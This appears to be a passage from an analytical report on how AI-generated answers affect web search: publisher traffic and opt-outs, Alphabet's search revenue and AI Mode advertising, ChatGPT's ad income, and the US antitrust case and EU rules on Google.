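However, Semrush found that the share of searches with AI Overviews that ended without a click fell from more than 45% in January 2025 to 38% in October, according to AdExchanger. People may have been learning to use the links. But Google was also adding overviews to more kinds of search, and if people had always clicked more often in those searches, the share would have fallen even if nobody changed their behavior.

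AI assistants replace few of the lost visits, partly because ChatGPT's users click through to websites far less often than Google's users do, as Shi and colleagues found. AdExchanger reports that ChatGPT sent publishers 1.2 billion visits between September and November 2025, 52% more than a year earlier, but all chatbots together accounted for less than 1% of publishers' referrals, according to Chartbeat.

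### Why websites keep supplying the answers

For two decades websites let Google copy their pages because Google sent them visitors. AI Overviews rely on the same pages but send fewer visitors back. Websites' consent to this copying is thus the kind of asset that Bresnahan, Greenstein and Henderson describe, because conventional search and generated answers both depend on it but on different terms. A company that offered only answers would have to pay websites for their material or persuade them some other way to share it.

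If the visits stop, websites may produce less. The best evidence is a study, cited by Zhang, Cui and Zhang, that found 25% fewer questions on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers help one another, within six months of ChatGPT's release. Evidence that people edit Wikipedia less is weaker, and nobody has yet shown that AI Overviews have reduced what publishers write.

Publishers first tried blocking AI companies' crawlers. A website can post a file called robots.txt that asks automated crawlers to stay away, and Liu identified about 22,000 sites that used it against AI companies before September 2026. Nearly two-thirds of those that blocked Google's AI training had used a one-click option from Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for websites. Reputable news sites block AI crawlers several times as often as sites that spread misinformation, so blocking may leave AI companies with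 worse material.

Blocking Google's AI training did not keep a site out of AI Overviews. Until 2026, a site could stay out only by leaving Google Search or giving up the text under its links, which also reduced its traffic. DMG Media, which publishes the Daily Mail, told the British authority that this was "not commercially viable." Some scholars call this arrangement tying, the same charge the US government brought over Windows and Internet Explorer.

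In June 2026 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority ordered Google to let publishers keep their content out of its AI features without a penalty in Search. On August 31 Google made a setting that does this available to websites worldwide, but hardly any used it. A week later, more than 99.5% of 14,871 sites that block AI crawlers were still appearing as sources in AI Overviews. Liu then tracked results for 129,000 search terms until mid-November and found no sign that sites left later. Relative to sites that blocked nothing, Google cited the blocking sites as often as before.

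Only a site's owner can see the setting, so Liu had to infer its use from missing citations. Liu could have missed a site that opted out for a few weeks. But brief opt-outs cannot explain why so many sites that had already refused AI training stayed in the overviews.

A website might stay in Google's overviews because it would lose visits by leaving on its own. Suppose a question brings a site 60 visits a month when Google shows no overview and 36 when it does. About 3 of the 36 come through links in the overview, roughly the share that Agarwal and Sen found. If only that site leaves, Google writes the overview from other sites' pages, and the site gets 33 visits. It would get all 60 back only if nearly every other site with the answer left too.

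Some sites get more of their clicks from the AI features, so they have even less reason to opt out. Zyppy, a search marketing firm, opted out for most of September and estimated that the features had supplied 21% of its clicks (Southern, 2026, *Google's AI Features Sent One Site An Estimated 21% Of Its Clicks*).

Publishers could do better by bargaining together for payment, as Liu suggests. Large publishers can already negotiate licenses on their own, but Agarwal and Sen point out that small ones have little bargaining power and that a license fee doesn't replace direct contact with readers. They also report that Reddit has been hesitant to renew its license with Google. Reddit gains from AI Overviews, so other sites have more reason to hesitate.

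Complaints have had mixed results. The Independent Publishers Alliance and two campaign groups complained to the European Commission and the British authority in June 2025, and the Commission opened an investigation that December. In the United States, the education company Chegg and the magazine publisher Penske Media sued Google, but a court dismissed both suits in 2026, and the companies have appealed. The judge in the government's search case had declined in September 2025 to order an opt-out because he had heard from no publisher and "there can be no cure without evidence to support it." Radsch (2026) argues in *No Cure Without Evidence?* that Agarwal and Sen's experiment now supplies that evidence, and notes that regulators in Brazil and India are also looking into the matter.

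### Google's reply

Google denies that it is depriving websites of traffic. In 2025 it wrote in *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks* that total clicks from Search to websites had been "relatively stable" over the year. In July 2026 Pichai said AI features were sending websites "billions of clicks" every week.

The first statement was plausible when Google made it. If overviews appeared on 15% of searches and each removed a quarter of a click, average clicks per search would fall by about 6%, and a similar rise in searches would offset that. With overviews on 43% of searches, clicks per search would fall by about 17%, and searches would have to rise by a fifth. Total clicks could also stay stable while many shifted from some sites to others, for instance from publishers to Reddit.

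The second statement leaves out the clicks that websites lose. Google could send billions of clicks through its AI features and still send fewer in all. It handles about 96 billion searches a week. If 41% of them showed an overview and each overview reduced clicks to websites by a quarter of a click, as in the experiment, websites would lose almost 10 billion clicks a week, even after counting those that come through the overviews. The real loss is probably smaller, because the experiment covered only Americans on desktop computers. Pichai gave no total for Search as a whole, so outsiders cannot check whether people's extra searching has offset the loss.

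## What happens to search revenue when answers replace result pages

On October 28, 2026, Google's parent company, Alphabet, reported that its Search revenue had grown 12% in a year. The next day its shares fell 12.6%, from $324.89 to $283.82. *Is AI Mode doomed?* (Rijo, 2026) calls it their worst day since trading began in 2004. The company lost about $482 billion in value, nearly twice what Search earns in a year. Investors had just learned, among other things, that a search in AI Mode earns Google less than an ordinary one.

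### How Google sells an advertisement

Advertisers tell Google in advance which searches interest them and the most they will pay for a click. When somebody makes one of those searches, Google runs an auction. Advertisers usually pay only when somebody clicks, so Google earns nothing from a high bid on an ad that nobody clicks. It therefore ranks ads by the bid multiplied by the estimated chance of a click. Each advertiser pays the lowest price per click that keeps its ad above the next ad. Google also considers the quality of the ad and the page it links to, and does not publish its exact formula.

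Three companies might bid to advertise to a traveler who searches for trains from Paris to Milan. The bids here are invented, and Google's minimum price is $0.50.

| Advertiser | Bid per click | Chance of a click | Bid × chance | Price per click | Google's income from 100 searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railway | $2.00 | 10% | $0.20 | $1.50 | $15.00 |
| Travel agent | $3.00 | 5% | $0.15 | $1.20 | $6.00 |
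| Bus company | $1.50 | 4% | $0.06 | $0.50 | $2.00 |

The travel agent bids the most but comes second, because people click its ad half as often as the railway's. The railway would keep first place with any bid above $1.50, so it pays $1.50.

An AI answer can cut this income in two ways. If it leaves room for only one ad, Google earns $15 from the 100 searches instead of $23. If the answer also satisfies half the people who would have clicked, Google earns $7.50. But the travel agent can no longer take the second slot, and if it raises its bid to $3.60, the railway has to pay $1.80 to stay ahead.

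Many searches earn nothing with or without an AI answer, since nobody bids to appear beside the height of Mont Blanc.

### Clicks and prices in 2026

Search revenue is the product of three numbers:

revenue = queries × ads clicked per query × price per click

Google does not publish its number of queries, but its quarterly filing gives the growth in paid clicks, which covers the first two terms together, and the growth in price per click. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* that third-quarter paid clicks rose 8% from a year earlier and the price per click rose 4%. Together these imply that revenue grew about 12% (1.08 × 1.04 = 1.123). Search revenue rose 12.0%, from $56.57 billion to $63.35 billion, and rounding can explain the small difference. Both the clicks and the revenue include ads in Gmail, Google Maps and Google Play.

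Search revenue had been growing faster earlier in the year, by 19% in the first quarter (Pichai, 2026, *Q1 2026 earnings call*) and 17% in the second (PPC Land, 2026). Paid clicks rose 11% over the first nine months, so they must have risen about 12.5% in the first half. The price per click rose 4% over the nine months too, so the slowdown came almost entirely from clicks.

Queries were growing faster than at any time in five years, but Google does not disclose the growth rate, so it is unclear whether people clicked fewer ads per query than a year earlier. Clicks per query rose about 1% if queries grew 7%, but fell about 6% if queries grew 15%. In either case, the year-over-year change in clicks per query was more than four percentage points worse in the third quarter than in the first half.

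Search revenue usually rises a little between the second and third quarters. It rose by about 2% in 2024 and more than 4% in 2025, but in 2026 it barely moved, from $63.3 billion to $63.35 billion. The third quarter of 2025 was unusually strong, with annual growth of 14.5%, according to a report in The Register quoted in Slashdot's *Google Struggling to Make AI Mode Searches Pay* (2026). Comparison with that quarter makes the drop in annual growth from 17% to 12% in 2026 look somewhat worse than it was, but the rise between quarters was still smaller than in 2024.

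### Google's reasons

Philipp Schindler, Alphabet's chief business officer, told investors that AI Mode's lower monetisation contributed to the slowdown, along with currency movements and changes in advertisers' spending, according to TechSpot's *Alphabet shares plunge over 10% as Google's AI search struggles* (2026). In *Google Search Queries Hit A 5-Year High, And Search Revenue Didn’t Follow* (2026), Forrester considers all but one of Google's reasons temporary. Exchange rates and advertising budgets tend to recover, but AI Mode's lower earnings will be temporary only if Google learns to sell as much advertising in a conversation as on a results page.

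Currency is the weakest of the three explanations. A stronger dollar makes a click in Paris worth fewer dollars, but doesn't change how many people click. It should slow the growth in price per click, but that growth was about the same all year. Rounding could hide a slowdown of about a point, and advertisers may have raised bids in their own currencies enough to offset the loss, but currency did not cause most of the problem. Changes in advertisers' spending are a better explanation, because an advertiser that uses up a smaller budget drops out of the auction and its ads stop getting clicks.

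Google has not disclosed how much less AI Mode earns than traditional search. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Alphabet shares fall 12.6% as AI Mode monetization trails traditional search*, rightly warns against treating this gap as the only cause of the fall. Simple arithmetic gives an idea of how much of the fall it could explain.

### What happens when the mix of queries changes

Let *r* be the revenue from an average ordinary query, *k* the revenue from a conversational query as a fraction of *r*, and *s* the share of all queries that are conversational. Average revenue per query is then:

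*r* × [1 − *s*(1 − *k*)]

Suppose conversational queries earn half as much as ordinary ones and their share of all queries rises from 1% to 7% over a year. Average revenue per query would fall 3%, from 0.995 to 0.965 times what an ordinary query earns. If the number of queries grew 15%, revenue would then grow about 11.5%. The 7% share is realistic, since Similarweb put AI Mode's share of Google searches at 6.8% in October 2026, but the assumption that conversational queries earn half as much is invented.

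The effect grows with AI Mode's share. The next table shows how much more or less Google would earn than it would from the same number of ordinary queries.

| A conversational query earns, compared with an ordinary one | 7% of queries conversational | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter as much | −5% | −15% | −38% |
| Half as much | −4% | −10% | −25% |
| Four-fifths as much | −1% | −4% | −10% |
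| A fifth more | +1% | +4% | +10% |

A loss of 3% built up over a year cannot explain a five-point drop in growth within one quarter. Even if AI Mode queries earned nothing, nearly all of the shift toward them would have had to happen between the spring and the summer.

AI Overviews could account for some of the rest. Similarweb estimates that they spread from 15% to 43% of U.S. searches in a year. If an overview reduced a search's advertising income by a tenth, that rise would cost Google nearly 3% of its U.S. Search revenue. Schindler told investors in 2025 that searches with overviews earned about as much as those without. Agarwal and Sen's experiment lends this some support, since overviews had no reliable effect on clicks in transactional searches, where advertisers pay most.

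### Are the extra queries really extra?

Schindler told investors that "the majority of AI Mode queries are incremental," meaning that people would not have made them on Google without AI Mode. An incremental query that earns little lowers the average revenue per query but still raises total revenue.

If Google handles 5 trillion searches a year, it earns about 5 cents in Search revenue per query. If an AI Mode query earns 2.5 cents, a hundred of them bring in $2.50. If 30 of those replaced ordinary Google searches, Google lost $1.50 in revenue from those searches and is $1.00 better off overall. If 70 did, it lost $3.50 and is $1.00 worse off. AI Mode adds revenue whenever the fraction of its queries that replace ordinary searches is smaller than AI Mode's revenue per query as a fraction of ordinary search's, which is one half in this example. Queries that would otherwise have gone to ChatGPT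 count as additions, because Google would have earned nothing from them.

If most AI Mode queries are incremental and each earns at least half as much as an ordinary query, AI Mode is raising Google's revenue and cannot have caused the slowdown. Schindler's two statements are compatible only if AI Mode queries earn a good deal less than half as much, or if he meant that revenue grew more slowly than queries, not that it was lower than it would have been without AI Mode.

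Whether a query is "incremental" also depends on how Google counts. A traveler who would once have made one search for trains may now ask AI Mode three questions. Two of those are incremental, although she is planning the same trip and will buy the same ticket. No outside experiment has measured how many queries AI Mode adds among people who choose to use it.

Google could measure how AI Mode affects its revenue by withholding the feature from a random group of users and comparing revenue per user in that group with revenue per user among everyone else. Technology companies routinely run such tests, so Google probably knows the answer, but it has published only the word "majority."

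### How answers could earn more

The formula for revenue suggests two remedies, more ads clicked per query and a higher price for each click.

Google had shown ads in AI Mode mainly in the United States until the week of its results, when it extended them to ten more countries, according to Rijo. Part of AI Mode's revenue shortfall may therefore come from conversations that carried no ads. Alphabet earns roughly half its revenue in the United States. If AI Mode earned four-fifths as much as ordinary search there and nothing elsewhere, it would earn about 40% as much worldwide, and putting ads in the remaining countries could double that figure. Google is also introducing ads in the United States that can appear after several questions in a conversation.

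The argument for higher prices is that people reveal more in a conversation. Pichai said that AI Mode queries are on average about three times as long as ordinary ones, and Abu-Fadel adds that about one in five includes voice, images or documents. A hotel can bid with more confidence for a traveler who has mentioned a late train and a six-year-old than for one who typed only "hotel Milan." If 2% of clicks lead to a booking that earns the hotel $50, a click is worth up to $1.00. If 5% do, it is worth up to $2.50, and Google could lose half the clicks and still earn more.

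Google has offered little evidence that this is happening. The price per click rose no faster in the third quarter than earlier in the year, and a higher average can also mean that advertisers are competing for fewer clicks. Schindler also described many AI Mode queries as "upper funnel," meaning they come from people still considering what to buy. These people may become valuable customers, but advertisers usually pay less to reach them than to reach someone ready to book. AI Mode's low income may therefore be partly due to the kinds of questions people ask there, which more advertising space would not change.

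Google solved a similar problem when people began searching on phones. In the third quarter of 2012, its average price per click fell 15% from a year earlier while paid clicks rose 33%. Investors worried about the price, but the extra clicks more than made up for it (1.33 × 0.85 = 1.13), and phones became a very large source of search advertising. But clicks were growing much faster than before, whereas in 2026 their growth slowed. Phones also still showed a page of links and ads, so Google could keep selling the same thing on a smaller screen.

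Higher prices can also hide a shrinking business. On the websites and apps that carry Google's ads, the number of ads shown fell 14% in the third quarter, while the price per ad shown rose 14%. AdMob, which places ads in apps, grew, while AdSense, which places them on websites, shrank. Google therefore bears a small part of the lost revenue when its summaries send websites fewer visitors. This partner business brought in $7.45 billion, about an eighth as much as Search.

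### What an answer costs

A generated answer uses more computing than a ranked list of links. Google has not published the cost of one answer. Pichai said in July that engineering and better hardware had brought the cost of AI Mode responses to its lowest level since launch, even as the answers became more capable.

Google's total computing bill can rise even as the cost per answer falls. If each answer costs half as much and people ask for six times as many, the total triples. At the share Similarweb reports, AI Mode would handle about 84 billion queries a quarter worldwide. Each extra cent per answer would then add about $840 million to Google's quarterly expenses, or 1.3% of Search revenue. If all those queries had replaced ordinary searches and each earned 2.5 cents less, Google would lose about $2.1 billion in quarterly revenue. Unless an answer costs several cents, Google would lose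 more from the missing advertising than it would spend on computing.

Alphabet's total spending is far larger, and most of it has little to do with search:

| Third quarter | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Search revenue | $56.6 billion | $63.35 billion |
| Cloud revenue | $15.2 billion | $30.7 billion |
| Capital spending | $24 billion | $51.4 billion |
| Operating income | $31.2 billion | $40.6 billion |
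| Free cash flow | $24.5 billion | −$9.1 billion |

Alphabet's free cash flow, the cash its operations bring in less what it spends on equipment and buildings, turned negative for the first time in the second quarter. Google's *Q4 earnings call* early in the year put capital spending for 2026 at $175 billion to $185 billion. By October the forecast was $195 billion to $205 billion, and Huamani (2026), in *Google misses Wall Street expectations, Alphabet stock sinks in early after-hours trading*, reports that Alphabet expects spending to "increase significantly" again in 2027. The company has also signed purchase commitments of $924 billion.

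Much of this equipment serves cloud customers, who had contracts for $568 billion of future revenue with Alphabet at the end of the quarter, so the negative cash flow cannot all be attributed to putting answers into Search. But the equipment will reduce profits for years. About two-thirds of the quarter's spending, or $34 billion, went on servers and networking. Spread over six years, that adds about $1.4 billion to expenses every quarter, and each further quarter of similar spending adds about another $1.4 billion per quarter.

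Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) puts the rise in operating income at 30%, to $40.58 billion, and attributes most of the fall in net income to losses on Alphabet's investments in other companies. Most of the increase in operating income came from the cloud business, which earned $11.12 billion, up from $3.59 billion. Operating income from the rest of Alphabet rose only from about $27.6 billion to $29.5 billion. It fell if we exclude European fines from both years, which were about $3.5 billion in 2025 and the $1.0 billion set aside for newer fines in 2026. The rest of Alphabet includes Waymo's driverless cars and much of the cost of developing Gemini, so this doesn't prove that Search became less profitable. But an 11% rise in revenue from Search, YouTube and Google's other services produced no visible rise in profit.

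The money Google pays phone makers, browser makers and partner websites for users and advertising space doesn't explain this either. These traffic acquisition costs rose about 10% to $16.4 billion, which was about a fifth of Google's advertising revenue, the same share as a year before.

### What ChatGPT earns

Most of OpenAI's income has come from subscriptions and businesses. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, put annualized revenue for 2025 at more than $20 billion, before ChatGPT carried any advertising. A subscription suits a product that people use for essays and code as well as questions. OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Plus in 2023 at $20 a month, which is as much as Google brings in from 400 average searches.

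Most people who use ChatGPT don't pay, and OpenAI has turned to advertising to earn money from them. OpenAI's Adam Fry said in November 2026 that the advertising business had passed $1 billion in annual recurring revenue within 200 days, a figure that projects current sales over a full year. Google's annual revenue did not pass $1 billion until 2003, five years after its founding, but OpenAI had a much easier start because it already had a huge audience and advertisers were used to buying ads online.

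As Ehsan notes, ChatGPT's $1 billion in advertising revenue is still small beside Google's income. It is about 0.4% of the roughly $253 billion a year that Search earns at its present rate. If ChatGPT handles a fifth as many searches as Google, as OpenAI says, it earns about a tenth of a cent from each, against Google's 5 cents. If it handles 7.5% as many, as seoClarity estimates, it earns about a quarter of a cent. The gap will probably narrow, since OpenAI has sold ads for less than a year, but ChatGPT has the same difficulty as AI Mode. Advertisers have long paid for search ads by the click, and Shi and colleagues found that few ChatGPT sessions lead to a visit to another site.

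Most of the money missing from Search has not gone to ChatGPT's advertising. A 3% shortfall in Google's revenue is about $1.9 billion a quarter, while ChatGPT's advertising brings in about $250 million. The rest may have gone to other advertising or stayed with the advertisers. Users gain too, as they did from free browsers, if they get a usable answer with fewer ads around it.

### Accepted early, or lost?

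Google has built AI Mode into ordinary search although each conversation earns less than the results page it replaces. This is consistent with accepting cannibalisation early, which means giving up some income from an old product to keep users from leaving for a rival's new one.

For a few days in early November, some observers thought Google was retreating from AI Mode. Several sites reported that Google was testing the removal of the AI Mode button from its search box, and one linked this to the fall in the share price. Rijo found that all the reports relied on one user's posted screenshot of a search box without the button, and that the user still had AI Mode in his other sessions. Google was also adding advertisers in new countries at the time, which it would have had little reason to do if it planned to abandon AI Mode.

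So far this policy has slowed growth. Search still earned 12% more than a year earlier, and people clicked on more of its ads. David Wagner, a portfolio manager at Aptus Capital Advisors, told the Associated Press that investors worried about AI "need to see Search accelerating, not decelerating." But a company that accepts cannibalisation will grow more slowly at first even if the policy is right, because its accounts show the lost income immediately but not the users it kept. The share price is not a much better guide to whether the policy is right, because Alphabet also missed forecasts for revenue and earnings that day. An $8.7 billion loss on its investments held down profits, and it was planning to spend still more.

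The alternative explanation is that Google is losing money unnecessarily. If most AI Mode users would have stayed with the ordinary results page, Google has replaced a profitable product with a less profitable one for little benefit. The household studies give some support to both explanations, because people who took up ChatGPT kept searching for months but eventually cut back by 20 to 40 percent. Google loses twice as much income when it loses a search altogether as when the search moves to AI Mode and earns half as much.

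The two explanations predict different figures for 2027. If Google is giving up profit to keep its users, growth in paid clicks should recover as ads spread through AI Mode, while queries keep growing quickly. If it is losing profit without any benefit, paid clicks will keep lagging behind queries even after the ads have reached most countries. Alphabet publishes paid clicks every quarter, but unless it also publishes query numbers, only its managers can make the full comparison.

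## Defaults, data and the courts

Google paid other companies $16.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026, partly to be the default search engine in their browsers and on their phones. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled in *United States v. Google* that such agreements had helped Google keep a monopoly illegally. By the time he chose the remedies a year later, AI assistants had become the main argument for both strict and lenient treatment of Google.

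### What Google paid for

Google had three kinds of agreement. Browser makers, chiefly Apple and Mozilla, made Google their default search engine in return for a share of the advertising revenue. Phone makers that wanted the Google Play store had to install Google Search and Chrome. Phone makers and mobile networks could also earn a share of the revenue from searches on their phones, at a higher rate if they used no other search engine. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, nearly all the phones under these revenue-sharing agreements earned the highest rate.

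Google's payments for default placement came to more than $26 billion in 2021, and Apple received an estimated $20 billion in 2022. Google's economic expert disclosed at trial that Apple received 36% of the revenue from searches in Safari, so those searches must have brought Google about $56 billion in 2022, roughly a third of its Search revenue. Half of all U.S. queries went through defaults covered by the agreements, and another 20% came from people who had downloaded Chrome themselves.

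Google tends to win the bidding because it earns more from each search. In an invented example, people make 100 searches on a phone. With Google as the default, 90 go to Google. With a rival as the default, 40 go to the rival and 50 still go to Google, because some people change the setting. The default is therefore worth 40 searches to either company, which is $2.00 to Google if it earns 5 cents a search and $1.20 to the rival if it earns 3 cents. Google will make the phone maker the better offer even if the two search engines are equally good.

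The size of the payments also suggests how much Google thought defaults mattered. A company that gives up 36% of the revenue from a browser's searches gains only if it would otherwise lose more than 36% of those searches. In the example, Google would pay $1.62 of its $4.50 and keep $2.88, which is 38 cents more than it would earn without the default. This inference is rough because the payments also gave Apple a reason not to build its own search engine. Eddy Cue, Apple's head of services, testified that he couldn't disagree with that description of the payments.

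### How many people change a default

The evidence on defaults seems contradictory until one separates asking people to choose from choosing for them.

| Change | Effect on Google | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Android phones in Europe ask users to pick a search engine | Share falls 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points | A study cited at the remedies hearing |
| U.S. desktop browsers ask users to pick | Share falls 1.3 points | A model built on a field experiment |
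| Firefox changes its U.S. default to Yahoo in late 2014 | Share of searches in Firefox falls from about 82% to 64% within a month | StatCounter |
| U.S. law stops Google paying for defaults | 31% of queries could move to rivals | The government's economist |

Hardly anyone leaves Google when a screen asks them to choose a search engine. But when Mozilla changed Firefox's default, nearly a fifth of the browser's U.S. searches moved to another engine, even though anyone could switch back in a few clicks. The court didn't believe the 31% estimate, which assumed that phone and browser makers would choose a different search engine once Google stopped paying, although Apple might well keep Google without being paid.

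The field experiment, by the economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues, helps explain the difference. When they paid Google users to try Bing for two weeks, about a third of those who accepted wanted to keep it afterward. Some people therefore prefer Google partly because they have never used anything else. Others prefer Google but don't notice when their default changes, or don't bother to change it back. The researchers estimated that making Bing the default on every U.S. desktop would cut Google's share substantially and leave users worse off overall, because many who prefer Google would stay on Bing.

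Geoffrey Manne, a critic of the ruling, replied in Reason's *Federal Court Rules That Google Illegally Maintained a Monopoly* that Google has 80% of searches even on Windows, where Bing is the default. This is good evidence that many people will go out of their way to use Google, though most of them do it by installing Chrome, which makes Google their default. In Microsoft's own browser, Edge, Bing handled about 80% of searches, according to evidence at the trial. People who keep Edge probably like Microsoft's products more than other people do, so that figure overstates the power of the default.

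People also rarely compare search engines. In *Market or Markets* (2024), only 1.8% of 99,248 search sessions included both a Google search and a Bing search. Users who never try the same question on both engines can't learn which one answers it better.

### Queries, data and quality

Being the default brings a search engine more queries, and the engine uses data from those queries to improve its results. If most people who search for the rules on folding bicycles skip the first result and settle on the third, the engine can move the third result up. Even a small engine gets enough clicks to do this for common searches, but rare searches are harder. Google handles about 13.7 billion searches a day, so it would receive a query that makes up one in a billion searches about 410 times a month. An engine a twentieth of the size would receive it about 20 times.

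Google had 89.2% of U.S. general search in 2020, or about eight times as many queries as all its rivals combined. On phones, its share was nearly 95%, or about nineteen times as many. The court also described a second loop, in which more users attract more advertisers, and the advertising revenue pays for better search and more defaults, which bring in more users.

Both loops probably help Google, but its market share can't show how much. That share rose from 80% in 2009 while the agreements were in force, but a better product alone would also have raised it. The judge accepted that Google was the best search engine, but ruled against the company because its contracts kept rivals from getting the queries and revenue they needed to compete.

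### What the court ordered

The government and a group of states asked the court to break the loops in several places. On September 2, 2025, Mehta granted part of their request.

| What the plaintiffs asked for | What the court decided |
|---|---|
| An end to exclusive contracts | Yes, for Search, Chrome, Google Assistant and the Gemini app. Google also can't make payments depend on keeping a default for more than a year |
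| A ban on paying for defaults | No |
| The sale of Chrome, and perhaps Android later | No |
| Access to Google's search data for rivals | Some index data and data on how users respond to results, but no advertising data |
| A right for rivals to buy Google's search results and ads | Yes, for five years, mostly on ordinary commercial terms |
| Screens that ask users to choose a search engine | No |
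| A judgment lasting up to ten years | Six years |

Mehta accepted the argument for a payment ban but worried about its side effects. If Google couldn't pay, phone and browser makers could either keep it as the default for free or take less money from a worse search engine. If Apple kept Google, Google would save tens of billions of dollars. Mozilla, which depends on the payments, feared that switching could put Firefox out of business, and Samsung warned of higher phone prices. Those witnesses all had money at stake, but the government's economist agreed that payments would probably fall at first, and she couldn't predict how long it would take for users to benefit.

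He kept Chrome out of the remedy because Google hadn't used it to impose the illegal contracts. He rejected choice screens partly because courts shouldn't design products and partly because European results suggested they would change little. Cue testified that a choice screen wouldn't matter until one of the options offered people something new.

The two sides then spent three months arguing over the wording. In the opinion accompanying the final judgment on December 5, 2025, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia decided which AI products the judgment covered. The plaintiffs' definition would have covered any product that used generative AI, including the tools in Gmail and Google Photos. Google's might have excluded anything that wasn't a phone app. Judge Mehta chose products for which answering questions on a wide range of topics is a main function.

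AI companies can also qualify to receive Google's data. They have to meet security standards, pose no risk to national security and show that they plan to compete in or with search. Google wanted companies to prove this again every year, since one might promise to compete, collect the data and then use it for something else. The plaintiffs called annual checks "red tape." Mehta sided with Google, but added that OpenAI, Microsoft and DuckDuckGo would have no trouble passing.

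Google had objected that AI assistants weren't part of the market it had monopolized. The judge answered by citing the Microsoft case, where a court had extended the remedies to server software although the original trial was about browsers and Java. In both cases, the new technology could threaten the monopoly in much the same way as the old one.

### How AI changed the case

Judge Mehta's 2024 ruling mentioned ChatGPT twice. His ruling a year later mentioned it 28 times, according to a CNBC count cited in *How AI Upended a Historic Antitrust Case Against Google* (Lima-Strong, 2025). "The emergence of GenAI changed the course of this case," he wrote. No witness at the 2023 trial had called AI products a near-term threat to search engines, but the first witness at the 2025 hearing talked almost entirely about them.

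The judge reasoned that a payment ban was less urgent if AI assistants could compete with Google where Bing had failed, and that a ban might also weaken Google in the assistant market, where it was behind. In 2023 Microsoft's chief executive had testified that investors treated internet search as a "no fly zone." Two years later they were putting hundreds of billions of dollars into companies whose products answered the same questions, and Google had no obvious lead over them. OpenAI estimated its share of the U.S. assistant market at about 85% in December 2024, against 7% for Gemini. Google estimated in March 2025 that ChatGPT handled 1.2 billion queries a day and Gemini 140 million.

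Apple's Eddy Cue testified that Google searches in Safari had recently fallen for the first time in 22 years, and he thought people's use of AI was the likely cause. Apple was considering adding AI products to Safari's list of search engines. Google responded publicly that its total queries were still growing, including those from Apple devices. Both statements can be true, because iPhone owners can also search in the Google app or in Chrome.

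Brennan (2025), in *Decision in US vs. Google Gets it Wrong on Generative AI*, argues that the judge overstated the threat to Google and understated what Google could do with its power. Brennan, who once worked at Google, works at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies. She points out that Google has its own phones, browser, operating system and data centers, and can use search profits to fund AI products that lose money. OpenAI was raising huge sums but expected to burn through $115 billion by 2029. Brennan takes cheap models such as DeepSeek's as a sign that models are becoming a commodity, in which case control over users would matter more than having the best model.

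The contrary view is that the market had already moved beyond conventional search. Reason Foundation's *Google avoids court-ordered breakup as AI revitalizes competition* doubts that any firm is still likely to build a conventional search engine to challenge Google, even with Google's data.

Brennan's argument about distribution looks weaker than her argument about money. Few of ChatGPT's users came to it through a default, and it still has a larger audience than Gemini, though Gemini's has grown faster. Money is a more serious problem for Google's rivals. Mehta hoped that Google "will not simply outbid competitors for distribution if superior products emerge." But as the phone example showed, the company that earns the most from each search makes the highest bid. ChatGPT's advertising earns far less per search than Google's, so OpenAI would have to pay for defaults largely with subscription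 revenue and investors' money.

The judge wrote that he was prepared to reconsider a payment ban, or a milder measure, if the other remedies failed to restore competition.

### The appeals

Both sides appealed. In July 2026 the government and the states asked the federal appeals court in Washington to uphold the finding that Google broke the law but reverse the decision on payments, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default* quotes the states' warning that Google would otherwise be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct."

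Google wants the appeals court to throw out the whole case. "Competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws," it argues in a brief quoted in MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). If Google wins on that point, the remedies, including rivals' access to its data, will be overturned along with the verdict. If the plaintiffs win on payments, the appeals court will probably send that question back to Mehta, who would have to reweigh the harm to Apple and Mozilla with newer evidence about AI.

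The Justice Department and Google jointly asked the D.C. Circuit to give the search appeal priority and schedule oral arguments as soon as December 9, 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. A decision will take longer, as it did in Microsoft's appeal, which the same court heard in February 2001 and decided that June.

The judgment is still open to dispute. Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes* reports that Google has accused the enforcers of demanding measures that go beyond Mehta's order. The judgment runs for six years from early 2026, so each month of dispute leaves rivals less time to use the data.

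### Europe's two laws

The European Union can make Google share data without first winning a court case, because its Digital Markets Act already requires Google to give other search engines data on queries, rankings and clicks, on fair terms and with personal information anonymized. In January 2026 the European Commission opened proceedings to specify how Google must do this. The proceedings cover which data Google must share, how it anonymizes personal information, what conditions it may set, and whether makers of AI chatbots qualify for access.

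The second of these matters most for quality. A query that only a handful of people have typed may identify one of them, so the easiest way to protect privacy is to leave out rare queries. DuckDuckGo complained in 2024 that Google's version of the dataset omitted about 99% of queries. Small engines most need help with rare queries, and OpenAI's index was weakest on them. A rule that protects privacy completely could therefore leave rivals with only the data they already have.

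The Commission opened a parallel proceeding on whether rival assistants can use the same Android phone features as Gemini, including those needed to respond to a spoken phrase or act inside other apps.

In August 2026 the Commission also designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under a different law, the Digital Services Act. The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU, and OpenAI had reported about 120 million for ChatGPT's search function in the six months to September 2025. A designated company has four months to begin meeting stricter duties, such as assessing the risks its service poses to society, paying for independent audits and giving researchers access to data. These safety and accountability rules don't entitle OpenAI to Google's data or require it to share its own with competitors.

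The designation still marks a change in how regulators see assistants. The same product now counts as a search engine under one European law and could benefit from Google's search data under another.

### Assistants look for their own way in

An assistant that depends on another company's browser can be displaced, as Netscape was on Windows. Assistant makers have therefore begun to build their own browsers, as Google did with Chrome. Perplexity, which makes an AI search service, released Comet to its highest-paying subscribers in July 2025 and made it free that October. OpenAI released Atlas the same month, first for Macs. Atlas sends questions typed into a new tab to ChatGPT, which can also read the page on the screen and carry out tasks on it.

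An OpenAI executive testified that the company would be interested in buying Chrome if the court forced Google to sell it. In August 2025 Perplexity offered $34.5 billion for the browser, nearly four times Perplexity's own valuation the previous December.

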